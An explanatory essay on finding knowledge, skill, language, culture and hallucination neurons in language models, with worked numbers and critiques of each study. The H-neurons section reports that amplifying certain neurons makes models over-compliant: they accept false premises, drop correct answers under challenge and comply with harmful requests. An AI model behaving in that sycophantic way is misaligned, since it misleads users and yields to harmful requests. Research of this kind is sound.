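The equation in the paper varies one neuron at a time, but the program probably doesn't, judging by its running time. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts on one graphics processor. Following the equation literally would take 20 gradients for each of 36,864 neurons on each prompt, or about 6.6 million gradients per fact. That would require half a million gradients per second, which isn't plausible. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together would take 20 gradients for each of 12 layers on each prompt, or 2,160 per fact, which the processor could easily compute in 13 seconds.

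Scaling all the neurons in a layer together changes what the score means. Suppose two neurons have activations $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, and the probability of the correct answer is $\sigma(2a_1+2a_2-1)$. The probability is 0.953 at these activations and 0.269 when both are zero.

- If the researcher varies one neuron and leaves the other alone, the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.731. Each neuron's score is 0.222.
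- If the researcher scales both together, their scores have to add up to the full 0.684. Each neuron gets half, or 0.342.

The joint score is higher because each neuron partly compensates for the loss of the other. The gap is much larger if the probability is $\sigma(10a_1+10a_2-5)$, because either neuron alone then keeps the probability close to 1. Removing one neuron lowers it by less than 0.01, so ablating single neurons would miss both. The joint method finds them because it gives each a score of about 0.50.

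If the program scales whole layers, the scores in a layer would add up to the effect of removing the entire layer, so a high score doesn't guarantee that removing that one neuron would matter. Someone who wants to find every neuron that contributes to an answer, including the backups, may even prefer this. But the scores would then need a separate check, which Dai and colleagues supplied by switching off the neurons they had found.

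### Thresholds and paraphrases

To get from scores to a short list of neurons, Dai and colleagues follow four steps for each fact:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the fact.
2. Compute every neuron's attribution score on each prompt.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than a set share of the prompts.

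The last step should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, because these change from one prompt to the next while the fact stays the same. Here is how it works for three neurons, with invented scores:

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1 of 4 |
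| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3 of 4 |
| *Score needed* | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | |

Neuron B has the highest score in the table but passes only on prompt 2, so the filter removes it. A and C remain if neurons must pass on more than 70% of the prompts, and only A remains if they must pass on more than 80%.

The number of knowledge neurons per fact therefore depends heavily on where the researcher sets the filter. Dai and colleagues chose a range of two to five neurons per fact before they ran the search, then adjusted the filter separately for each relation until the average fell within that range. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) summarises their claim as two to five neurons holding each fact, but the small number follows from the range they chose and is not a discovery about BERT.

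The cut-off in step 3 is relative to the highest score, so at least one neuron passes on any prompt where some neuron has a positive score, even if the model gives the correct answer almost no probability. For example, a neuron that raises the probability of the correct city from 0.0005 to 0.0007 can still qualify.

The filter also can't remove neurons that promote the answer word regardless of the fact. All the prompts for Ireland's capital have "Dublin" as the correct answer, so a neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely in any sentence about Ireland would pass the filter. So would a neuron that promotes city names in general.

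The example prompts in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source reimplementation, unintentionally illustrate the problem. The prompts for France's capital include "The eiffel tower is situated in ___" and "___ is the most populous city in france", neither of which states that Paris is the capital. Neurons that pass the test on all of these prompts are more likely to be connected with the word "Paris" than with the relation "capital". A sensible remedy, which is on the developer's to-do list, is to add negative examples that express a different fact in the same way. This would exclude a neuron that also raised the probability of "Madrid" on a prompt about Spain's capital.

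### The neurons found in BERT

The activation baseline uses a neuron's activation as its score and puts it through the same filter.

| | Attribution score | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
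| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on text with both entities | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on text with only the head entity | 0.019 | 2.312 |

Two facts with different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average under the attribution method, whereas the baseline returns nearly half the same neurons for both. The attribution method is clearly more specific, but its overlap is still roughly 200 times what chance would produce. Two random sets of about four neurons out of 36,864 would share 0.0005 neurons on average.

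In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues list the neurons for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. Neuron 1122 of layer 10 is on both lists. The relations are different, but both answers are capital cities, so this neuron may help to predict cities rather than express either fact. That could explain some of the overlap, but two examples aren't enough to show it.

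Facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30% of the average list. These neurons could be connected with the relation, but the facts also share sentence templates, a type of answer, and sometimes the answer itself, such as "Asia" for two Asian countries. The overlap figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the neurons were in the top layers of the model. Dai and colleagues point out that this agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that value vectors matched the next word only from layer 11 of 16 upward. The concentration in the top layers may partly reflect the choice to score neurons at the position of the blank, since the model turns that position's vector into an answer in those layers.

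### Switching the neurons off and doubling them

The probability changes in the table are averages across all the relations. For one relation, "developer", zeroing the baseline neurons made the correct answer more likely.

The percentages are also relative to the starting probability. If the probability of "Dublin" starts at 0.80, a fall of 29.03% brings it to 0.57. "Dublin" is still the model's top answer, because no other word can have more than 0.43. If it starts at 0.30, the same fall brings it to 0.21, and another word could overtake it. Dai and colleagues don't report how often zeroing the neurons changed the answer. According to a University of Toronto page about *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, editing such neurons shifts probabilities by a large amount, but not enough to change the model's predictions.

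A fall was almost certain, because the search picked neurons whose removal should lower the probability of the correct answer. Dai and colleagues also don't mention using new prompts for this test. The 29% fall does confirm that the approximations work and that a few of the model's 36,864 neurons are enough for a noticeable effect, which was not guaranteed.

Doubling is a better test because the search only looked at activations between zero and the normal value, and the probability might not keep rising beyond that. Doubling the activation of the made-up neuron above to 4 only raises the probability from 0.953 to 0.999, because it was already close to 1. A rise of 31% is possible only if the probability starts below 0.77, so BERT can't have been close to certain about the facts where doubling helped this much.

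In the earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues made a different comparison by applying the same changes while the model answered a prompt about an unrelated fact. On average, the probability of the unrelated answer fell by 0.39% when they zeroed the neurons and by 0.15% when they doubled them. This is evidence that the neurons don't simply affect every answer, which the comparison with the baseline can't show. However, the averages combine increases and decreases, so larger changes in both directions may have cancelled out.

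The effects on the intended facts were also larger in that version, at −37.03% and +46.42%. It used a sample of 50 facts per relation, a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and a fixed requirement that neurons pass on more than half of the prompts. These settings gave 5.99 neurons per fact instead of 4.13. Changing more neurons probably explains some of the difference, although the sample of facts changed too. Dai and colleagues first wrote that the neurons "control" the expression of knowledge, but later weakened this to "affect".

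The reimplementation *knowledge neurons* repeated these tests with the earlier version's settings on a variant of the same model that ignores capital letters. Its results look broadly similar, except that predictions for unrelated facts changed somewhat more. The developer suspects this is because the replication picked the "unrelated" facts without checking that their relations were different, so some may even have been the same fact. The repository also extends the method to models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters), but it reports no comparable evaluation for them. ParaRel doesn't suit such models because the answer is often not at the end of the sentence.

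### Activity on text from the web

All of these tests used ParaRel's templates, so the neurons might work only for sentences in that style. To check, Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect new text. For each fact, they gathered up to ten texts containing both the head and the tail entity (Ireland and Dublin) and up to ten chosen only for containing the head entity. They blanked out the tail entity in the first group and a random word in the second.

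The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the first group and 0.019 on the second. On randomly chosen text the average was −0.018, which is possible because BERT's activation function can output slightly negative values. The neurons therefore respond to text that wasn't used to find them.

However, the two groups also differ in the kind of word that is missing. The blank always stands for a name like "Dublin" in the first group, but it could stand for any word, including "the", in the second. A neuron that promotes city names would therefore be more active in the first group even if it had nothing to do with Ireland or capitals. A fairer comparison would keep "Dublin" as the missing word and change only whether the sentence says that Dublin is the capital.

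A few of the examples in the paper do this:

| Text, with "Dublin" blanked out for the model | Average activation |
|---|---|
| A traveller's account that describes Dublin as Ireland's capital | 6.36 |
| A plain statement that Dublin is Ireland's capital | 5.77 |
| A sentence praising Dublin as a place to visit, without calling it the capital | 1.27 |
| A sentence promoting things to enjoy in Dublin, also without calling it the capital | −0.30 |

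The missing word is the same in all four texts, but the neurons are much more active when the sentence mentions the capital. A neuron that promoted only the word "Dublin" would not show this pattern so clearly. The examples for Kuwait's continent and a footballer's birthplace show much the same pattern. But the examples are only the two texts with the highest activation and the two with the lowest, for each of three chosen facts, and Dai and colleagues do not report how often the pattern holds.

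### Rewriting and erasing facts

If a few neurons have a large effect on an answer, changing their weights might change the answer permanently, without retraining the model. Dai and colleagues tried this in two small case studies.

In the first, they tried to replace one answer with another, for example to make BERT name a different city as Ireland's capital. They took the neurons for the fact and dropped any that also appeared for 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. For each remaining neuron, they changed the value vector $v_i$, which is what the neuron adds to the layer's output:

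$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

Here $t$ is the model's word vector for the old answer and $t'$ is its word vector for the new one. Whenever the neuron is active, it now pushes the output away from the old word and much more strongly towards the new one. They did this for ten facts per relation that BERT had answered correctly, then repeated it with the same number of random neurons.

| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
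|---|---|---|
| The model's answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer became the top answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The edit succeeded for about a third of the facts. For another 14%, the model's answer changed to something other than the intended one, and for just over half it stayed the same. This is notable for a change to about four neurons, but the method is far from reliable for correcting a model.

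Random neurons are a weak baseline because changing a value vector has an effect only if the neuron is active on the prompt, and a random neuron's activation may well be close to zero. Writing $8t'$ into the value vector of any strongly active neuron would push the model towards the new word, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the old fact. A comparison with the neurons from the activation baseline would have been more informative, but Dai and colleagues did not report one here.

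The last two rows of the table measure side effects. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the correct words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of about 100. Editing the knowledge neurons damaged facts with the same relation less than editing random neurons did, but damaged facts with other relations more. Dai and colleagues consider the damage small. In the erasing study, perplexity on other relations started between 120 and 144, so a rise of 7.2 would be about 5–6%.

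In the second study, they tried to remove whole relations that often involve personal information. They found the 20 neurons that appeared most often across a relation's facts and set their value vectors to zero, so the neurons could no longer add anything to the output on any input.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
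| Place of birth | 1,450.0 | 2,996.0 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 | 5,202.0 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage was mostly confined to the targeted relation, which is the most encouraging part of the result. But the percentages overstate how much knowledge the edit removed, because BERT mostly couldn't predict these birthplaces to begin with. Its perplexity of 1,450 before the edit means that it gave the correct birthplace a probability of about 0.07% on a typical prompt. The edit lowered this to about 0.03%.

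BERT predicted only one of the four relations, country of citizenship, moderately well. For that relation, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. Anyone hoping to remove private information from the model would want a much larger drop. The study also has no comparison with random neurons.

### Limits of the method

Dai and colleagues present both case studies as a proof of concept and leave precise editing to future work. They also note that the size of the effects depends on how widely a relation's neurons are spread. Changing four neurons will have less influence on a fact that involves many, so a small effect doesn't mean the model lacks the fact.

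Their experiments cover only fill-in-the-blank prompts, and a model may express knowledge in less direct ways. They call it an open question whether a transformer can use stored knowledge for purposes such as reasoning. For example, answering which sea is nearest to Ireland's capital depends on the same fact, but neither the question nor the answer contains the word "Dublin". The experiments don't show whether the same neurons would affect that answer.

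The blank also has to stand for a single word, which excludes many names and all longer answers. Later attribution methods have tried to remove this restriction. Dai and colleagues expect the method to work for other kinds of knowledge and other models, but they tested neither. They also left open how knowledge neurons interact. These interactions can affect the scores, as the two-neuron example shows, because a neuron's importance can depend on whether another neuron compensates for it.

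Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey that attribution methods identify the neurons that matter for a prediction but do not show what those neurons have learned. Dai and colleagues work around this limit by treating the answer itself as the concept, but a neuron on the list for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) might still respond to capitals, to Irish places or to any sentence that calls for a city. Sajjad and colleagues recommend combining attribution with a corpus search, which would show what else activates the neuron.

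## From single facts to skills, behaviours and longer answers

Dai and colleagues' method explains a single probability, the probability that BERT fills a blank with a particular word. Most language models today are decoder models, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. People mostly use them to write answers many tokens long. Each token in such an answer has its own probability, and many tokens, such as "the", have little to do with the answer's content.

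The MLP layers have changed as well. Models such as Llama and Mistral use a gated version, which Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, write as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\bigl(xW_U\odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_G)\bigr)\,W_D$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each neuron $i$ now has two numbers, $u_i$ from $xW_U$ and the gate $g_i$ from $\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_G)$. The neuron adds $u_ig_iv_i$ to the layer's output, where $v_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_D$.

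Some researchers treat $u_i$ as the activation, some use the gate and some use the product of the two. The choice makes no difference for ablation, because setting any of the three to zero removes the neuron's contribution. It does matter for methods that count how often a neuron is active. If the gate is 2 and $u_i$ is −3, a count of positive gates includes the neuron, even though the neuron subtracts $6v_i$ from the output.

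Chen and colleagues compute integrated gradients for $u_i$ because they found that it picked out better neurons than the gate. This is puzzling, since the two should give identical scores. By the chain rule,

$$u_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial u_i}=u_ig_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial (u_ig_i)}=g_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial g_i}$$

and scaling either number up from zero scales the product in the same way. The difference probably comes from the program, for example if it scales the number that goes into SiLU instead of the one that comes out.

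### Turning a long answer into one letter

Chen and colleagues deal with long answers by turning each question into a multiple-choice question. Their method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA), has four steps:

1. Add wrong options, drawn at random from answers in the same subject, and tell the model to output only the letter of the right one. Use three prompt templates and shuffle the options.
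2. Score each neuron by integrated gradients on the correct answer, add up its scores over the templates, and divide by the total for all neurons.
3. Multiply the score by a weight that is lower for neurons that also score highly on many other questions.
4. Keep the 20 neurons with the highest results, then remove any that scored highly on more than 30% of the questions.

The weight in step 3 is

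$$\mathrm{ica}(n)=\log\frac{|C|}{c_n+1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $c_n$ is the number on which neuron $n$ passes a threshold, set at 0.2 times the highest score. Search engines use a similar formula to play down words that occur in nearly every document. With 100 questions and invented scores, it works like this:

| Neuron | Attribution score | Questions on which it passes | Weight | Result |
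|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 2 | 3.51 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.015 | 25 | 1.35 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.018, then removed in step 4 |

Neuron C has the highest attribution score, but it responds to so many questions that it carries little information about any of them. Dai and colleagues' filter would not remove it, because that filter only compares different wordings of the same fact.

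The multiple-choice format makes this cleaning more necessary, because a neuron that promotes "B" helps whenever B is the right option, whatever the question is about. Chen and colleagues checked which words the removed neurons promote and found punctuation, common words such as "and", and the option letters "B" and "C".

They ran the method mainly on Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons, nearly ten times as many as the base version of BERT. One set of questions covered six school subjects, and another covered facts in six languages. The method returned about 13 neurons per question for the subjects and 15 for the languages. Chen and colleagues then doubled these neurons or set them to zero, and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on related questions by the average change on unrelated ones:

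| Method | Subjects, doubled | Languages, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Most active neurons | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Dai and colleagues' score, adapted | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without step 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA with common neurons left in | 2.8 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Full QRNCA | 4.4 | 41.2 | 5.6 | 36.0 |

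A ratio of 1 means the intervention affected unrelated questions as much as related ones. By this measure, doubling the neurons chosen by the adapted version of Dai and colleagues' score was no more specific to a school subject than doubling random neurons. The two filters account for most of QRNCA's advantage on this measure.

However, a ratio can rise because the effect on the target grows or because the side effects shrink. Chen and colleagues also counted how often an intervention switched an answer from right to wrong or the reverse. On the language questions, doubling QRNCA's neurons switched 16.6% of answers, compared with 14.3% for the adapted earlier score. These rates are much closer than the ratios of 41.2 and 6.7, so the filters seem to have mainly reduced side effects there. On the school subjects, the rates were 12.6% for QRNCA and 1.4% for the earlier score, which suggests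 that the effect on the target grew as well.

The ratios for languages may be higher partly because languages share fewer neurons. Any two subjects had 35–49% of their neurons in common, compared with 2–13% for any two languages. Changing the neurons for biology is therefore more likely to affect the answer to a chemistry question than changing the neurons for Arabic is to affect the answer to a question in French.

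Chen and colleagues report consistent results on Mistral-7B. But both the search and the interventions use multiple-choice questions. Picking the right explanation from a list is easier than writing it, especially if the randomly drawn wrong options look out of place. The experiments don't show whether the same neurons matter when the model writes the long answer itself.

### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

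QRNCA took 120 seconds per question on three graphics processors. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, developed a method that needs only one run of the model and no gradients. It relies on the fact that each attention and MLP layer in a transformer adds its output to each token's vector. At the end, the model converts the resulting vector into a probability for each word.

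This conversion also works on an unfinished vector. To score a neuron, Yu and Ananiadou take the vector $x$ that enters its MLP layer and convert it into probabilities twice, with and without the neuron's contribution:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(n)=\log p(w\mid x+a_nv_n)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the correct next word. They illustrate a neuron's effect with a vocabulary of four words. Suppose the words have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the neuron acts, so the first word has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores raises that probability to 0.20, so the neuron's importance score is about 1.8. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because only the differences between words matter. Checking only how much a neuron adds to the correct word's score is therefore not enough.

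The logarithm makes a difference in the middle layers, where the correct word usually still has a very low probability. A neuron that raises this probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 0.0009 to the probability but 2.3 to its logarithm. A later neuron that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the probability and 0.18 to the logarithm. In Llama-7B, scoring by the plain increase in probability selected neurons only in layers 23 to 31, while the logarithmic score selected them from layer 17 upward.

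Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven others that also need only one run. They used questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, and kept those where the correct word was among the model's ten most likely and ahead of other words of its type. For each sentence, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero:

| How they chose the ten neurons | Correct word's probability, GPT-2 large | Correct word's probability, Llama-7B |
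|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation × 1/rank of the correct word | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of the activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that high activation is a poor predictor of a neuron's effect. The logarithmic score did best by a narrow margin. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they didn't compare this score with gradient-based methods, so the results don't show whether it finds better neurons than integrated gradients.

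This ablation is a more independent test than the one in BERT, because Dai and colleagues' score already approximates the effect of removing a neuron. Yu and Ananiadou's score leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output. The ablation includes those effects, and the chosen neurons still mattered.

The score finds only what Yu and Ananiadou call *value neurons*, which push directly towards the answer. They also wanted to find the *query neurons* that activate them. A value neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its key $k_i$ with the incoming vector $x$. Since $x$ is a sum, the dot product splits into a contribution from each earlier neuron $j$ (leaving out the parts of $x$ that don't come from neurons):

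$$x\cdot k_i=\sum_j a_j\,(v_j\cdot k_i)$$

An earlier neuron with a large term in this sum helps switch on the value neuron, even if it does not promote the answer directly. Yu and Ananiadou apply the same idea to attention, treating each dimension inside an attention head as a neuron. They find that MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons, which activate the deep MLP neurons that promote the answer. They also include query neurons at other positions in the sentence, whereas Dai and colleagues search only at the blank.

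Setting 1,000 shallow query neurons to zero for each sentence cut the correct word's probability by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. Zeroing 200 attention neurons and 100 MLP value neurons cut it by more than 99%. Dai and colleagues changed far fewer neurons, only about four. Random neurons are also a weak baseline, because removing 1,000 important neurons might damage the model's answers to any question. Yu and Ananiadou did test specificity for whole attention heads. In Llama-7B, removing the top heads for one type of answer cut the correct word's probability by 48.2%, while removing heads for an unrelated type cut it by 8.7%.

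They point out that the scores of the top 100 MLP neurons add up to about as much as the scores of all the neurons together. This comparison makes the knowledge look more concentrated than it is, because positive and negative scores cancel in the overall total. For languages in Llama-7B, all the MLP scores add up to 2.5, but the positive ones alone add up to 77.4. The top 100 contribute 6.4, or about 8% of the positive total. Changing a few hundred neurons is enough to destroy the answer, but thousands of others make it more likely and thousands make it less likely.

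The value neurons are also easier to label. For example, one in GPT-2 promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland". Yu and Ananiadou found few query neurons with a readable meaning, even though the model depends on them just as heavily.

### Task labels

A researcher can follow the probability of "Dublin" through a network because it is one word. Broader targets such as sentiment or French have no single word to follow, so researchers collect two or more sets of inputs that differ in the target and look for neurons that behave differently on them. They are choosing neurons by co-occurrence, as Mu and Andreas do, and they then intervene to check the effect.

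Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, contrasted texts with different labels in a classification task, such as positive and negative film reviews. They used RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT. For each task, they trained a few artificial token vectors that, when placed before the text, make the unchanged model perform the task. They then recorded each neuron's activation at these tokens.

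The selection score treats each neuron as a classifier. The neuron predicts "positive" when its activation is above its average over the training examples and "negative" otherwise, and its score is its accuracy on new examples. Wang and colleagues subtract accuracies below 50% from 100%, because a neuron that is reliably wrong is just as informative. They take the best artificial token in each of five training runs and average the results. On two sentiment tasks, the best single neuron reached about 92%, the same as the whole model. On a third task, the best neurons reached 56%, compared with 70% for the whole model.

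As a causal check, they added random noise to neurons in order of their scores, and accuracy fell much faster than when the order was random. Noise in neurons chosen for another sentiment task also did more harm than noise in neurons chosen for an unrelated type of task. This makes it unlikely that the neurons are merely important for everything the model does.

### Languages

In *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), Tang and colleagues contrasted texts in different languages, using the base versions of LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts with the share of tokens in each language on which a neuron is active. It rescales these shares to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages:

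| Neuron | Active on French | Active on Russian | Active on Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.51 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Neuron C has the lowest entropy but hardly ever fires, so the method also needs a minimum level of activity. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Tang and colleagues set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron that responds to two languages can still qualify as specific to both.

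*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on these thresholds. In the two models it studied, a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) notes that LAPE counts a neuron in a gated layer as active when its gate is positive, so the score doesn't reflect the size or direction of the neuron's contribution.

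The contrast also doesn't show what the neuron responds to. Russian differs from French in its alphabet as well as its grammar and vocabulary, so a neuron that detects Cyrillic letters would get an excellent score. The title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), a study that uses LAPE, indicates that the alphabet matters more.

A causal check for language neurons has to show that changing them affects one language more than others. Chen and colleagues' interventions on Llama-2-7B did this, with effects 36 to 41 times as large on the target language as on others. But they chose their neurons with QRNCA, so the result is better evidence that language neurons exist than that LAPE finds them.

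### Cultures

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested LAPE on a different target, culture. They used questions about images from 25 cultures, defined mostly by country and language, such as Ireland and Irish. All the questions were in English so that the search wouldn't simply find language neurons. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Zhao and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies that report culture neurons in text-only models.

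They recorded activations on half of the questions, using only those that the model answered correctly. Their own score, ConAct, is the difference between a neuron's activation probability for its top culture and for the runner-up. A neuron that is active on 40% of tokens for Ireland, 38% for Bulgaria and 5% for everything else scores only 0.02, because it doesn't separate Ireland from Bulgaria. Zhao and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons for each culture, switched them off, and measured accuracy on the other half of the questions:

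| Model | Score | Change on the same culture (points) | Average change on other cultures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| Pangea-7B | LAPE | −0.74 | −0.37 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | LAPE | −4.43 | −4.44 |

The last row shows why the comparison with other cultures is essential. The neurons LAPE found in LLaVA were the most important for the target culture, but they were equally important for every other culture.

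ConAct's neurons are clearly more specific in Qwen and Pangea, but the effects are modest. On the 163 test questions about Ireland, a fall of 5.52 points would mean nine answers. In LLaVA, no score produced a gap as large as one point between the target culture and the others. The neurons may also respond to something narrower than a culture, such as its food or buildings, since the questions show these.

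### Hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. They asked each model each trivia question ten times. They then compared 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly with 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting that it didn't know.

Their measure of a neuron's activity compares the length of the vector it adds with the length of the layer's whole output $h$:

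$$\mathrm{CETT}_n=\frac{\lVert a_nv_n\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

This measure is zero for a neuron whose value vector is zero, however active the neuron is. It doesn't show whether the neuron pushes towards a true or a false answer, because a length has no sign. Gao and colleagues averaged the measure over the tokens that contain the answer and trained a linear classifier to recognise hallucinations from these averages. The training included a penalty on large weights that sets most of them to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

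H-neurons made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in all six models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier recognised hallucinations with 82.7% accuracy on trivia questions, compared with 68.4% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the figures were 96.7% and 69.6%. Gao and colleagues describe the advantage over random neurons as consistent across all models and settings, but on the questions about invented things, Llama-3.1-8B's H-neurons scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

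To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to satisfy the user, and that hallucination is one result of it. The trend was not smooth in every model, and their plots don't show the effect of amplifying other neurons by the same amount.

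### Testing the hallucination neurons again

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, to test whether the method finds *the* neurons for hallucination or just some neurons that predict it. They used general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from web searches (NQ-Open).

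There is a mathematical reason to doubt the first. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1. The choice between these two splits is therefore arbitrary. A penalty on *squared* weights would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

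Cavus and colleagues ran three tests for this problem on Gemma, and set a warning level for each:

| Test | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-neurons that correlate strongly with a neuron outside the set | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | above 30% |
| Average overlap between sets when they resampled the training data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
| H-neurons that a squared penalty also ranks at the top | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

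The overlap in the second row is the intersection over union of two sets of neurons. The method failed every test on every dataset, although it came close on the second test with BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues call their thresholds only rules of thumb, but most of the results aren't near the thresholds.

A fourth test compared the H-neurons across datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. The first two overlaps are larger than chance would produce. One neuron in layer 16 was an H-neuron both for TriviaQA in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for future experiments, though they didn't ablate it on its own.

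Detection did replicate, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemma's classifiers reached 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's were slightly lower on each.

Cavus and colleagues say that these results exceed the original ones on the first two datasets, but they compare the margin by which their AUROC exceeds 0.5 with Gao and colleagues' gain in accuracy over random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the figures match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B itself. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hallucinated and correct answers, allows a fairer comparison. It was lower than the original accuracy on TriviaQA (71% compared with 77%) and NQ-Open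 (63% compared with 71%), but much higher on BioASQ (92% compared with 71%).

The classifiers transferred unevenly between datasets. The one trained on TriviaQA worked well on BioASQ, with an AUROC of 0.868, and fairly well on NQ-Open, with 0.721. The one trained on BioASQ reached only 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two datasets, which means it tended to rank hallucinations slightly above correct answers. Its yes-or-no classifications were no better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 50% on both.

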